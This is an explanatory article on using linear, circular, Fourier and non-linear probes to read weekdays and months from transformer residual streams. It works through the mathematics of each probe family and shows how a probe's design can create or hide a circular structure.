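# Linear probes for weekdays and months in transformer residual streams: how the choice of probe shapes what is found

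## What does it mean to read a weekday from a transformer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute with long lists of numbers rather than words. When a model processes the word "Monday", one of these lists encodes the day of the week along with much other information. A linear probe is a small formula that researchers fit to such lists to recover one chosen fact, here the weekday or the month. Weekdays and months are an unusual test case because they repeat in a cycle, with Monday following Sunday and January following December. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports days or months arranged around a circle inside three models, GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Such a finding depends partly on the kind of probe used, and a successful probe does not by itself show that the model uses the information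 the probe recovered.

### Following "Monday" through the model

Engels and colleagues gave their models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", each after a short line introducing the task as day-of-the-week maths, and checked which day the model ranked highest as the next word. The 49 prompts paired each of the seven days with each duration from one to seven days. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29.

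A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Treat each of the five words here as one token. For each token the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a fixed table; in Mistral 7B the list has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers then does the work. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the vector at every token and adds something to it. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update at layer ℓ is

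h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h is the vector at one token. The attention part brings in information from the vectors at other tokens. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small non-linear network) works on each token's vector alone. Because layers only ever add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, for one input, is an activation.

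The vectors at "Monday" and "is" matter most for the weekday. The vector at "Monday" starts as the table entry for that word, so it identifies the day before any layer has run. Attention in these models cannot draw on words that come after the current one, so later layers can mix in "Two days from" but nothing that follows "Monday". The vector at "is" starts with no information about Monday. The model's answer comes from this last vector, so some layer has to copy the day there, and Engels and colleagues found that this happens at around layers 15 to 17.

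A claim that a model "holds the weekday" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the token. At the last token, the claim is also ambiguous about which day it means, because the vector may encode both the day in the question, Monday, and the day in the answer, Wednesday.

### Fitting a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave probes their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached simple classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice itself to studies of word vectors from 2015.

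The procedure is short. A researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token each time, and writes the correct label beside it, say "Monday". The model itself stays frozen: nothing in the exercise alters its weights. The researcher then fits the probe's own weights so that it predicts the labels from the activations, and scores it on prompts that played no part in the fitting. A linear readout has the form

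ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, sums the results and adds b. Geometrically, it measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. A probe with several outputs has one such formula for each. A probe that classifies activations by weekday converts its outputs into one probability per day.

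Scoring on held-out prompts matters because a linear probe with 4,096 weights, fitted to only 49 prompts, can match almost any set of labels, including random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would be meaningless. Engels and colleagues guarded against this overfitting by compressing each activation to five numbers before fitting.

When the target is a number, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

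R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The top sum is the probe's total squared error, and the bottom sum is the total squared error from always guessing the average, ȳ. If the days are numbered 0 to 6, the average is 3 and the bottom sum is 28. A probe that misses every day by one has a top sum of 7, so its R² is 0.75. Perfect prediction gives 1, guessing the average gives 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out prompts.

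A probe's high score reflects how information is arranged as well as whether it is present. No layer can add information about the input that was missing from the layers before it. Yet the probes that Alain and Bengio fitted to ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, misclassified 99 per cent of held-out pictures at the input and 31 per cent near the output. The pixels already contained the information, and the network rearranged it until a weighted sum could pick it out. Similarly, the word "Monday" already identifies the day, so the interesting question at that token is how the model arranges the seven days relative to one another.

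### Why the week does not fit on a number line

If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, Sunday and Monday are six apart, further than any other pair, even though they are neighbours in the week. A linear probe's output is a weighted sum, so its output at the midpoint of two activations is always the average of its outputs for the two. If a probe outputs 6 for Sunday and 0 for Monday, it outputs 3, which is Thursday, at the midpoint of their activations. Starting the count on a different day only moves the gap to another pair of neighbouring days.

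An angle removes it. Put day k at the angle 2πk/7 on a circle, about 51 degrees per day, and describe its position by two coordinates:

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Every day is 0.87 from each of its neighbours, including Sunday from Monday, and the point halfway between Sunday and Monday has an angle between theirs. The encoding needs both coordinates because the angle alone, in degrees, would jump from 309 on Sunday back to 0 on Monday. For months, the 7 becomes a 12 and each step is 30 degrees. Engels and colleagues used this encoding as the target of what they call a circular probe, a linear map with two outputs.

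### Other ways to look, and ways to intervene

A probe needs labels, so it can recover only what a researcher already thought to look for. Two common methods need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and researchers often plot the activations along the first few to see what shape they form. These directions may not carry the concept of interest, a weakness that Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and Engels and colleagues found GPT-2's circles by grouping dictionary directions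 that point in similar ways.

PCA and sparse autoencoders describe activations. Patching, ablation and steering change activations partway through a run, and the remaining layers compute from the changed values.

Patching replaces all or part of an activation with its value on another input. If the model gets the day in "Two days from Monday is" from the vector at "Monday", then replacing that vector with the one at "Friday" in "Two days from Friday is" should change its answer from Wednesday to Sunday.

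Ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies in a chosen subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). For a single direction w, it replaces h with h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w. If the model's answers get worse, this suggests that the removed part mattered. Unchanged answers are only weak evidence that it didn't, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

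Steering changes an activation to push the output a particular way, most simply by adding a chosen vector at some strength. If the output shifts as predicted, that is evidence of causal influence, though the added vector may disturb several features at once.

### One direction or a plane

The usual reason for expecting a weighted sum of activations to recover a concept is the linear representation hypothesis. In its one-dimensional form, the hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction in activation space. Adding that direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the length of the activation along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which this holds for all concepts, from a weaker one, in which it holds for some, and they regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than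 a law. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

The transformer's architecture may help explain why linear methods work. Parts of a transformer, including the final scoring of next tokens, pass information through linear maps. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that for such a map to decode a feature, the feature must sit in the same subspace whatever the sentence around it. The argument assumes rather than shows that the feature is linearly decodable. It also doesn't fix the size of the subspace, and for a concept with seven values, their bound allows up to six dimensions.

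A circle of weekdays needs two directions. It lies in a plane, and two linear readouts, one per coordinate, recover it completely, so in that sense it is linear. Along the cosine axis alone, however, Tuesday coincides with Sunday at 0.62, Wednesday with Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday with Friday at −0.90. Tilting the axis breaks these exact ties but still projects opposite sides of the circle onto the same range of values.

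Engels and colleagues therefore split the hypothesis, as historically stated, into two claims: that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and that a model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. Their circles are evidence against the first claim, but the second can still hold if some of the summed representations have more than one dimension.

### What can be read and what is used

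The model and the probe learn separately, which Belinkov sees as the main limitation of probing. The probe is trained on saved activations, so its score describes what they contain, not how the model uses them. They may well contain more than the model needs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output. A probe can therefore read a fact that the model doesn't use. The fact may be a side effect of other processing, appear too late to affect the answer, or lie in a subspace that never affects the final output. *Probes and Validity*, a short set of notes on the method, explains some of these cases.

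Early tests of whether models use the information that probes find had mixed results. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, which improved the model's performance on tests of subject-verb agreement. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce performance much.

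A linear probe can also miss information that the model uses. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 much as days wrap round at 7, and replaced the usual linear final step with a non-linear one. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. The result may not carry over to ordinary language models, because their final step is linear, but it does mean that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that information is absent or unused.

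GPT-2's activations contain the seven days in order around a circle, but it answered only 8 of Engels and colleagues' 49 weekday prompts correctly, and random guessing would get about 7. GPT-2 may use the circle for something other than date arithmetic. To find out, a researcher would have to change the circle and see what happens to the output.

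## Which probes can read a cyclic variable, and what does each assume?

Before researchers can change a circle of weekdays inside a model, they have to find it. What they find depends on the target they set for the probe (a day number, a class, an angle) and on how much computation they allow between the activation and the answer. Five families of probe recur in the work on days, months and digits. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, fitted four of them to the same activations to read a digit from 0 to 9. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used the fifth, the Fourier probe, to study how a model adds. Adapted to weekdays, the families look like this:

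| Family | Target | Formula | Loss | Outputs | Weights, if h has 4,096 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar regression | Day number, 0 to 6 | ŷ = w · h + b | Squared error | 1 | 4,096 |
| Logistic regression | One of seven classes | sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ; the largest score wins | Cross-entropy | 7 | 28,672 |
| Circular probe | Cosine and sine of the day's angle | (ĉ, ŝ) = P h | Squared error | 2 | 8,192 |
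| Fourier probes | Cosine and sine of 2πn/T, for a number n and a period T | ĉ = u · h + b, ŝ = v · h + b′ | Squared error | 2 per period | 8,192 per period |
| Small non-linear network | One of seven classes | s = W₂ g(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂; the largest score wins | Cross-entropy | 7 | About 2.1 million |

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct day, averaged over prompts. The function g replaces negative numbers with zero; without it, the last formula would reduce to a linear probe. The network's weight count is for 512 hidden units, the size Sun and his co-authors chose. For months, every 7 becomes 12.

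### The circular probe, step by step

Engels and colleagues fitted their circular probe to the activations at the token that names the day, such as "Monday" in the prompt "Two days from Monday is". Fitting the probe takes two steps, and converting its output into a day takes two more.

1. **Compress.** PCA finds the five directions along which the activations for the 49 prompts vary most. With those directions as the rows of a matrix W, the product z = W h reduces each activation to five numbers.
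2. **Fit.** Least squares chooses the 2-by-5 matrix P that minimises the sum, over all prompts, of ‖P z − (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))‖², where a is the number of the day in the prompt.
3. **Recover the angle.** For a new activation, P z gives an estimated cosine ĉ and an estimated sine ŝ, and the angle is θ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ).
4. **Round.** The estimated day is 7θ/2π, rounded to the nearest whole number, with 7 counting as 0.

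Engels and colleagues needed only the first two steps because they wanted a plane in which to intervene. The angle step comes from *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024). Levy and Geva used circular probes to read the digits of numbers, so they had 10 where step 4 has 7.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation compresses to z = (2.0, −1.0, 4.0, 0.5, −2.0), and that the fitted weights are (0.10, 0.20, −0.05, 0, 0.02) for the cosine and (0.05, −0.10, 0.15, 0.10, −0.02) for the sine. Multiplying z by each set of weights and summing gives the point (−0.24, 0.89). Its angle is 105 degrees, which at 51.4 degrees per day is 2.04 days and rounds to 2, or Wednesday. The point lies slightly inside the circle, where a perfect Wednesday would be at (−0.22, 0.97), but the probe uses only the angle to choose the day.

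The function atan2 computes an angle from both coordinates separately. A plain arctangent of ŝ/ĉ gives the same angle for (−0.24, 0.89) and the opposite point, (0.24, −0.89), because the two ratios are equal. Most software returns atan2 as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so Sunday comes out near −51 and needs 360 added. The rounding also has to wrap, because an angle of 350 degrees converts to 6.8, which rounds to 7 and must wrap to 0, the number for Monday.

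Compressing the activations to their top five directions before fitting the probe cuts the number of weights from 8,192 to 10. Feucht and her co-authors, who repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, call it particularly effective for small datasets. However, the probe cannot detect a circle that lies outside those five directions.

If the probe succeeds on held-out prompts, some linear map takes the activations to a circle with the days in order. The days may not form a circle in the activations, because least squares can fit a map that stretches an ellipse into a circle. If the probe fails, the activations may still encode the day, either in directions that PCA discarded or in an arrangement with no cyclic order.

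Sun and colleagues trained their circular probe on the decoded digit, 10θ/2π, and penalised its distance from the true digit on the number line. This loss brings back the gap between 9 and 0 that the angle was supposed to remove. If the true digit is 0, an output of 9.9 is only 0.1 away on the circle, but the loss treats it as an error of 9.9. Squared error on the two coordinates avoids this problem.

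### A line of days from a perfect heptagon

Imagine activations as tidy as they could possibly be. Day k sits exactly at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), so the seven days form a regular heptagon, and nothing else varies. A circular probe reads these activations perfectly. A researcher who had never thought of a circle might instead fit scalar regression to the numbers 0 to 6:

ŷ = C + A cos(2πk/7) + B sin(2πk/7)

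Over the week, the cosine and the sine each average zero, their products sum to zero, and their squares each sum to 3.5. Least squares can therefore work out each weight separately:

C = average day number = 3

A = Σ k cos(2πk/7) / 3.5 = −3.5 / 3.5 = −1

B = Σ k sin(2πk/7) / 3.5 = −7.27 / 3.5 = −2.08

The variation that the probe predicts is 3.5 × (A² + B²) = 3.5 × 5.31 = 18.6. The total variation of the day numbers is 28, so R² = 18.6 / 28 = 0.66. The outputs are:

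| Day | True number | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 |

From Tuesday to Saturday the outputs rise in the right order, and their correlation with the true numbers is 0.81. However, the activations form a circle, and the probe projects it onto a single direction. This puts Monday and Sunday, the two ends of the count, closer to the middle. After rounding, only Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday are correct. The ordering and high correlation could easily be mistaken for evidence that the activations lie along a line encoding how late in the week a day falls.

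Refitting the linear probe with the week numbered from a different day is a quick way to tell a circle from a line. If the days form a regular heptagon, R² is 0.66 whichever day the count starts on, though the probe finds a different direction each time. If the model instead stored the days on a line from Monday to Sunday, R² would be 1 with the count starting on Monday and 0.06 with it starting on Tuesday.

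### More harmonics, straighter lines

An R² of 0.66 is the limit for a scalar probe only if the activations hold a single circle. They may hold more. Any list of seven numbers, one per day, splits into its average and three harmonics, with coordinates

(cos(2πmk/7), sin(2πmk/7)) for m = 1, 2, 3.

In the first harmonic, the days lie in order around a circle at the corners of a regular heptagon. In the second, each day is about 103 degrees after the previous one, so the week goes around the circle twice, and joining the days in order draws a seven-pointed star. In the third, the step is about 154 degrees and the week goes around three times. A fourth would repeat the third in the opposite direction.

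Repeating the least-squares calculation for harmonic m gives weights of −1 and −cot(πm/7), and the harmonic accounts for a variation of 3.5 / sin²(πm/7). For the three harmonics, this is 18.59, 5.73 and 3.68, which add up to exactly 28. A scalar probe that can use the first two harmonics therefore accounts for (18.59 + 5.73) / 28 = 0.87 of the variation, and one that can use all three accounts for 1.00.

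| Harmonics in the activations | Dimensions | Best R² for the day number |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.66 |
| First and second | 4 | 0.87 |
| All three | 6 | 1.00 |

Months follow the same pattern but need more components to reach a perfect fit. Twelve points have five circles and a sixth component that alternates between two values, for eleven dimensions in total. Adding the components one at a time gives R² values of 0.63, 0.79, 0.88, 0.93, 0.98 and 1.00 for the month number.

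In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues prove a general version of this result for word embeddings, simpler models that give each word one fixed vector. Under their assumptions, the principal components of an evenly spaced cyclic concept are the harmonics. If the slower harmonics are stronger, the best linear probe for position adds up the first terms of a Fourier series, which builds a function out of waves. The probe's error comes from the missing terms, and for a one-dimensional concept it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components kept. They tested this prediction on historical years, which do not wrap round, using embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

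The routine choice of how many principal components to keep can change the reported shape. If the activations contain all three harmonics and the slowest is the strongest, a researcher who keeps two components will find a clean circle and a poor linear fit, while one who keeps six will find a perfect linear fit. That perfect fit is almost no evidence of order, because six weights and a constant can fit any seven numbers.

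### Why a classifier cannot see order

Logistic regression makes no assumption about which days are neighbours. It gives each day its own weight vector and turns the seven scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₀) + … + exp(s₆))

This works perfectly on the heptagon. Each corner sticks out, so a straight line can separate it from the other six. One solution is to point each day's weight vector at that day's corner. An activation for Monday then scores 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less than zero for the rest. Making the weight vectors ten times as long doesn't change the ranking, but it raises the probability of the right day to 96 per cent.

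If Tuesday and Friday trade places on the heptagon, the circular probe can no longer map the days to their correct positions using only these two dimensions, but the classifier scores exactly as before once the weight vectors for those two days are swapped.

In fact it doesn't need corners at all. Write μᵢ for the class mean of day i. The squared distance from an activation to that mean is

‖h − μᵢ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μᵢ · h + ‖μᵢ‖²

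The first term is the same for every day, so picking the nearest mean only requires comparing weighted sums of h. A linear classifier can do this whether the seven days lie on a circle, lie on a straight line or are scattered at random, provided that they occupy different positions and individual activations stay close to their own day's mean. Its success therefore shows only that the days are distinguishable.

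The second condition is easy to overlook because plots often show only class means. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem for numbers classified by their remainder after division by T. If the numbers' vectors have no periodic component at period T, meaning no power at any of its harmonics, the class means coincide and no linear classifier can beat chance. The reverse doesn't hold, because the periodic component can be arbitrarily strong while the best linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance. In their construction, the class means differ along the same line on which each class is spread out. Increasing the spread makes the classes interleave without moving their means.

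The same could happen with weekdays. Averaged over hundreds of prompts, the seven means might form a clear circle, even if another factor, such as the number of days to add, moves the activation in any single prompt further than the day does. Testing either a seven-way probe or a circular probe on individual activations would reveal this.

Fu and colleagues point out that a classifier with T classes can use T − 1 dimensions, or six for the days of the week, whereas a circular probe has only two. A circular probe that decodes every day correctly is also a seven-way classifier whose weight vectors all lie in a single plane and follow the order of the week, so its success is a stronger finding than the classifier's. If the classifier succeeds and the circular probe fails, the model probably separates the days without arranging them in a cycle that the circular probe could recover.

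### Fourier probes and the choice of period

Apart from the compression step, a circular probe for weekdays is a Fourier probe with the period fixed at 7. Fourier probes can also use other periods, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which cycle the model uses or whether the number it holds has wrapped round yet.

Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on addition prompts of the form "a+b=", with both numbers between 1 and 199. They took Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token and fitted one readout for the sine and one for the cosine of 2π(a + b)/T, for every period T up to 150. In the middle layers, R² was clearly high for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal at longer periods was strong but more diffuse, and following earlier work, they singled out periods 50 and 100.

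Six months after August, month 8, is month 14, which wraps around to month 2, February. A probe with period 12 maps 14 and 2 to the same point, while a probe with period 10 maps 14 to the same point as 4. Success with period 12 suggests that the activation holds a month, and success with period 10 that it holds the last digit of the sum before it wraps around to a month number. Feucht and her co-authors then used such probes to steer the model's answers about dates.

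At period 2, a circular probe's target is just two points, one for odd numbers and one for even, because the sine of a whole number's angle is always zero. At very long periods, the curve is nearly straight. For the numbers 0 to 6 and a period of 100, the sine is within about 2 per cent of a straight line, so the probe is in effect doing scalar regression. A sweep over whole-number periods will miss the second and third harmonics of the week, whose periods are 3.5 and 2.33 days. Failure at one period is weak evidence about the others, and failure at all of them would be compatible with seven separable classes in no particular order.

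### How much should a probe be allowed to compute?

The small non-linear network is the most powerful of the five. On the heptagon, it could be trained to output the exact day number, including the jump between Sunday and Monday. It could also separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, although no straight line in the plane does so. Success shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the target, but not that the model has worked it out. If the network fails despite plenty of data and competent training, that is stronger evidence that the information is absent than a linear probe's failure would be.

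Between linear probes and networks lie polynomial probes, which may multiply readouts together. They make the difficulty easy to see, because of two identities from school trigonometry:

cos 2θ = cos² θ − sin² θ

sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ

A quadratic probe can compute the second harmonic by squaring and multiplying the heptagon's two coordinates. It therefore reaches an R² of 0.87 when fitted to the day number on activations that contain only the first harmonic, and a cubic probe reaches 1.00. A linear probe gets the same scores when the activations contain the extra harmonics, so the quadratic probe's score does not show whether the model or the probe produced the second harmonic.

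The more a probe can compute, the less we can infer about the model from its success, which is the argument for weak probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for each word's part of speech. Then they built a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary. Each word kept its label wherever it appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them correctly only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

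| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the meaningless one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

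Selectivity has become a standard baseline, and Barez and colleagues still describe it as one in 2026. But it depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the part-of-speech control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Selectivity has a more basic problem with weekdays. If the control task gives each day some other day's label, a seven-way classifier can learn the false labels exactly as easily as the true ones, so its selectivity is zero by construction. A useful control for weekdays has to scramble the order of the days and test a probe that depends on that order.

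Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They argue that probing should estimate how much information the activations carry about the target, and that a weak probe underestimates it. If the seven days are equally common, the uncertainty about the day is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. A probe with a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 1.31 bits about the day, and a better probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits shows that they carry at least 2.31. Because both figures are lower bounds, the researcher should always prefer the probe that gives the higher one, however complex it is. On this view, there is no real distinction between a probe that extracts information from the activations and one that has "just learned the task", as Hewitt and Liang feared.

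This account of information is hard to fault, but information is too coarse a measure here. Pimentel and colleagues themselves show that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations for a whole sentence carry exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. They conclude that the field needs a better definition of how easy something is to extract. Activations from the language model BERT gave a higher estimate for part of speech than a control that ignored context, but in only five of the eleven languages they tested. Usually the word alone was enough, as it is with "Monday".

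Whether a weak or a strong probe is better seems to depend on the question. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), which draws on similar debates in neuroscience, argues that the research goal should determine the class of probe. A strong probe is worth using to test whether any information about the day has reached the last token by a given layer, because a weak one could miss it. But a strong probe is close to useless for testing whether the days lie on a circle, because it can produce whatever shape the target specifies.

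One compromise is to report results for several levels of complexity. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends looking at the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because researchers can game either one alone. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a principled way to choose these levels. Two models can give identical outputs while using different internal coordinates, and Lee and Kondor prove that at the final layer, under standard assumptions, such coordinates differ only by an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). A fair family of probes should be able to read the same things in either set of coordinates. They show that the only families that can do this with a fixed, finite number of adjustable weights, combined linearly, are the polynomials up to some degree, with linear probes at degree 1.

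On a task that depended on agreement between two tokens, a degree-2 probe built from a product of readouts beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points on AUROC (where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100). Under Lee and Kondor's condition, the usual method for fitting circular probes also has a weakness. Its PCA step keeps the five directions along which activations vary most, and stretching one direction of the activation space can change which five those are. The PCA step therefore makes the result depend on the model's particular coordinates, even though the linear fit that follows does not.

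If the weekdays lie at the corners of a heptagon, though, changing the probe's target removes the need for a more powerful probe. Scalar regression needs cubic terms to recover the day number perfectly. A linear probe that predicts the cosine and sine of the day's angle needs no polynomial terms. The only non-linear step is a fixed arctangent, with no weights to fit, that converts the two outputs into the day.

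## Could the probe be inventing the circle?

A circular probe is linear, but a linear map fitted to only seven days has enough freedom to produce a perfect circle of weekdays from activations that have nothing to do with the calendar. This follows from simple counting and needs no experiment.

### Seven points, six dimensions

Two points always fit on a line, three in a plane, and seven in a six-dimensional space. Suppose every activation equals the class mean for its day, and the seven means do not fit in fewer than six dimensions. A linear readout then has six useful weights and a constant, which are enough to match any seven targets exactly. A circular probe is a pair of such readouts, so it can map the seven means to any seven points in a plane, including a regular heptagon with the days in calendar order.

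The probe can produce a heptagon that runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Sunday, Saturday, Thursday just as easily as one in calendar order. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to put seven days on seven corners. Turning the heptagon (seven ways) or flipping it over (two ways) does not change which days are neighbours, so 5,040 / 14 = 360 distinct orders remain. The probe fits all of them with an R² of 1.

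Compressing the activations to five principal components, as Engels and colleagues did, helps less than one might expect. Suppose the differences between days fill all five. The probe then sees five of the six dimensions. If the targets are shuffled at random among the days, each dimension accounts for an equal share of their variance on average, so a probe that sees k dimensions reaches

average R² = k/6 for days, and k/11 for months.

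| Components kept | Average R², shuffled week | Average R², shuffled year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With five components, then, a meaningless order of the week still scores 5/6 on average. No order scores below 0.5 when averaged over the cosine and the sine, because the one missing dimension can contain at most half of the variance in the two targets. Months are a harder test, because a shuffled year averages only 5/11 and there are 11!/2, or about 20 million, distinct orders.

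On real prompts the figure for a shuffled week is probably lower, because the five components also capture variation from things other than the day. Engels and colleagues note that much of the linear structure in their plots came from the number of days to add.

Testing on held-out prompts cannot rule out that the probe is inventing the circle. The 49 weekday prompts contain each day seven times, so a random test set of ten will almost always leave every day represented in training. A probe that has learned to put Tuesday in Friday's place will do the same when given a new prompt about Tuesday. Held-out prompts can reveal that a probe has memorised the quirks of individual prompts, but not that it has memorised where to put each of the seven day names.

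### The circles inside an unordered week

If a model encoded nothing about the order of the week, it might store the days as a simplex, a set of points all equally far from one another. Three such points form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and seven need six dimensions. A simplex is the natural way to encode unordered categories, and the simplest version, called one-hot, gives each day its own coordinate.

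Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent categories as polytopes, flat-sided shapes that include simplices. A critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, one of which grouped "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These also formed simplices, as did animal categories when the critique replaced the model's trained output vectors with random ones. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Seven unrelated vectors of equal length are therefore almost equally far apart before any training, so a simplex is the sensible null hypothesis for weekdays.

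A simplex contains the calendar circle. Projecting the one-hot code onto the plane of the first harmonic puts day k at

√(2/7) × (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

a perfect heptagon of radius 0.53. The other two harmonics give heptagons of exactly the same size, with the days in other orders:

| Days between neighbours | Order round the circle | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| One | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun | 1/3 |
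| Two | Mon, Wed, Fri, Sun, Tue, Thu, Sat | 1/3 |
| Three | Mon, Thu, Sun, Wed, Sat, Tue, Fri | 1/3 |

Each of the 360 circular orders of the weekdays has its own plane in which the simplex appears as a heptagon of radius 0.53. A probe that finds the calendar circle in a simplex does so because the researcher specified that order, and it could have found any of the other 359 circles equally well.

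The arrangement of the days reflects calendar order only if the circles differ in size. If the circle that steps by one day is larger than those that step by two and three, neighbouring days are closer together than they would be in the simplex. Karkada and colleagues trace this kind of imbalance to the statistics of language. A useful test must therefore be sensitive to the relative sizes of the circles, unlike fitting a probe to all seven days.

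### Leaving out a whole day

One way to test whether the probe is inventing the circle is to fit it to six days and check where it places the seventh. If the activations form a flat heptagon, any three days determine the linear map, the other three fit the same map, and the probe places the seventh day exactly at its correct position on the circle.

With a simplex, the probe fits the six training days perfectly, in whatever order the researcher likes, but they contain no information about the direction in which the seventh lies. Least squares, in its usual smallest-weights form, gives that direction a weight of zero. The missing corner of a simplex sits directly "above" the centre of the other six, so the probe outputs the average of their six targets. All seven targets sum to zero, which makes this average

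−(1/6) × (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The probe places the missing day on the opposite side of the circle from its correct position, at one sixth of the radius. Monday, for example, lands between Thursday and Friday. After rounding to the nearest day, the probe gets none of the seven days right, while random guessing would get one right on average.

Real activations probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Let the calendar circle have radius r₁ and the other two circles radius r. Working through the same least-squares problem gives a prediction along the missing day's own axis, at a distance from the centre of

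1 − 3.5 / (1 + 2r₁²/r²).

Equal radii give −1/6, as before. If the calendar circle is twice as large as the others, the missing day appears at the right angle and 0.61 of the full radius. The sign changes when r₁ is about 1.12 times r, so without noise, a calendar circle slightly more than 12 per cent larger than the others puts every missing day at the right angle. Reporting only accuracy shows whether the calendar order has an advantage but omits the radius, which is more informative because it shows how large that advantage is.

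The test also requires the average activation and the principal components to be computed from the six training days alone. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues has no constant term, which is harmless if the average has been subtracted first. But if that average includes the missing day, the seven centred means sum to zero, so the missing day's mean equals minus the sum of the other six. A probe without a constant term will then place the missing day perfectly even if the days form a simplex, whichever of the 360 possible circular orders it is trained on.

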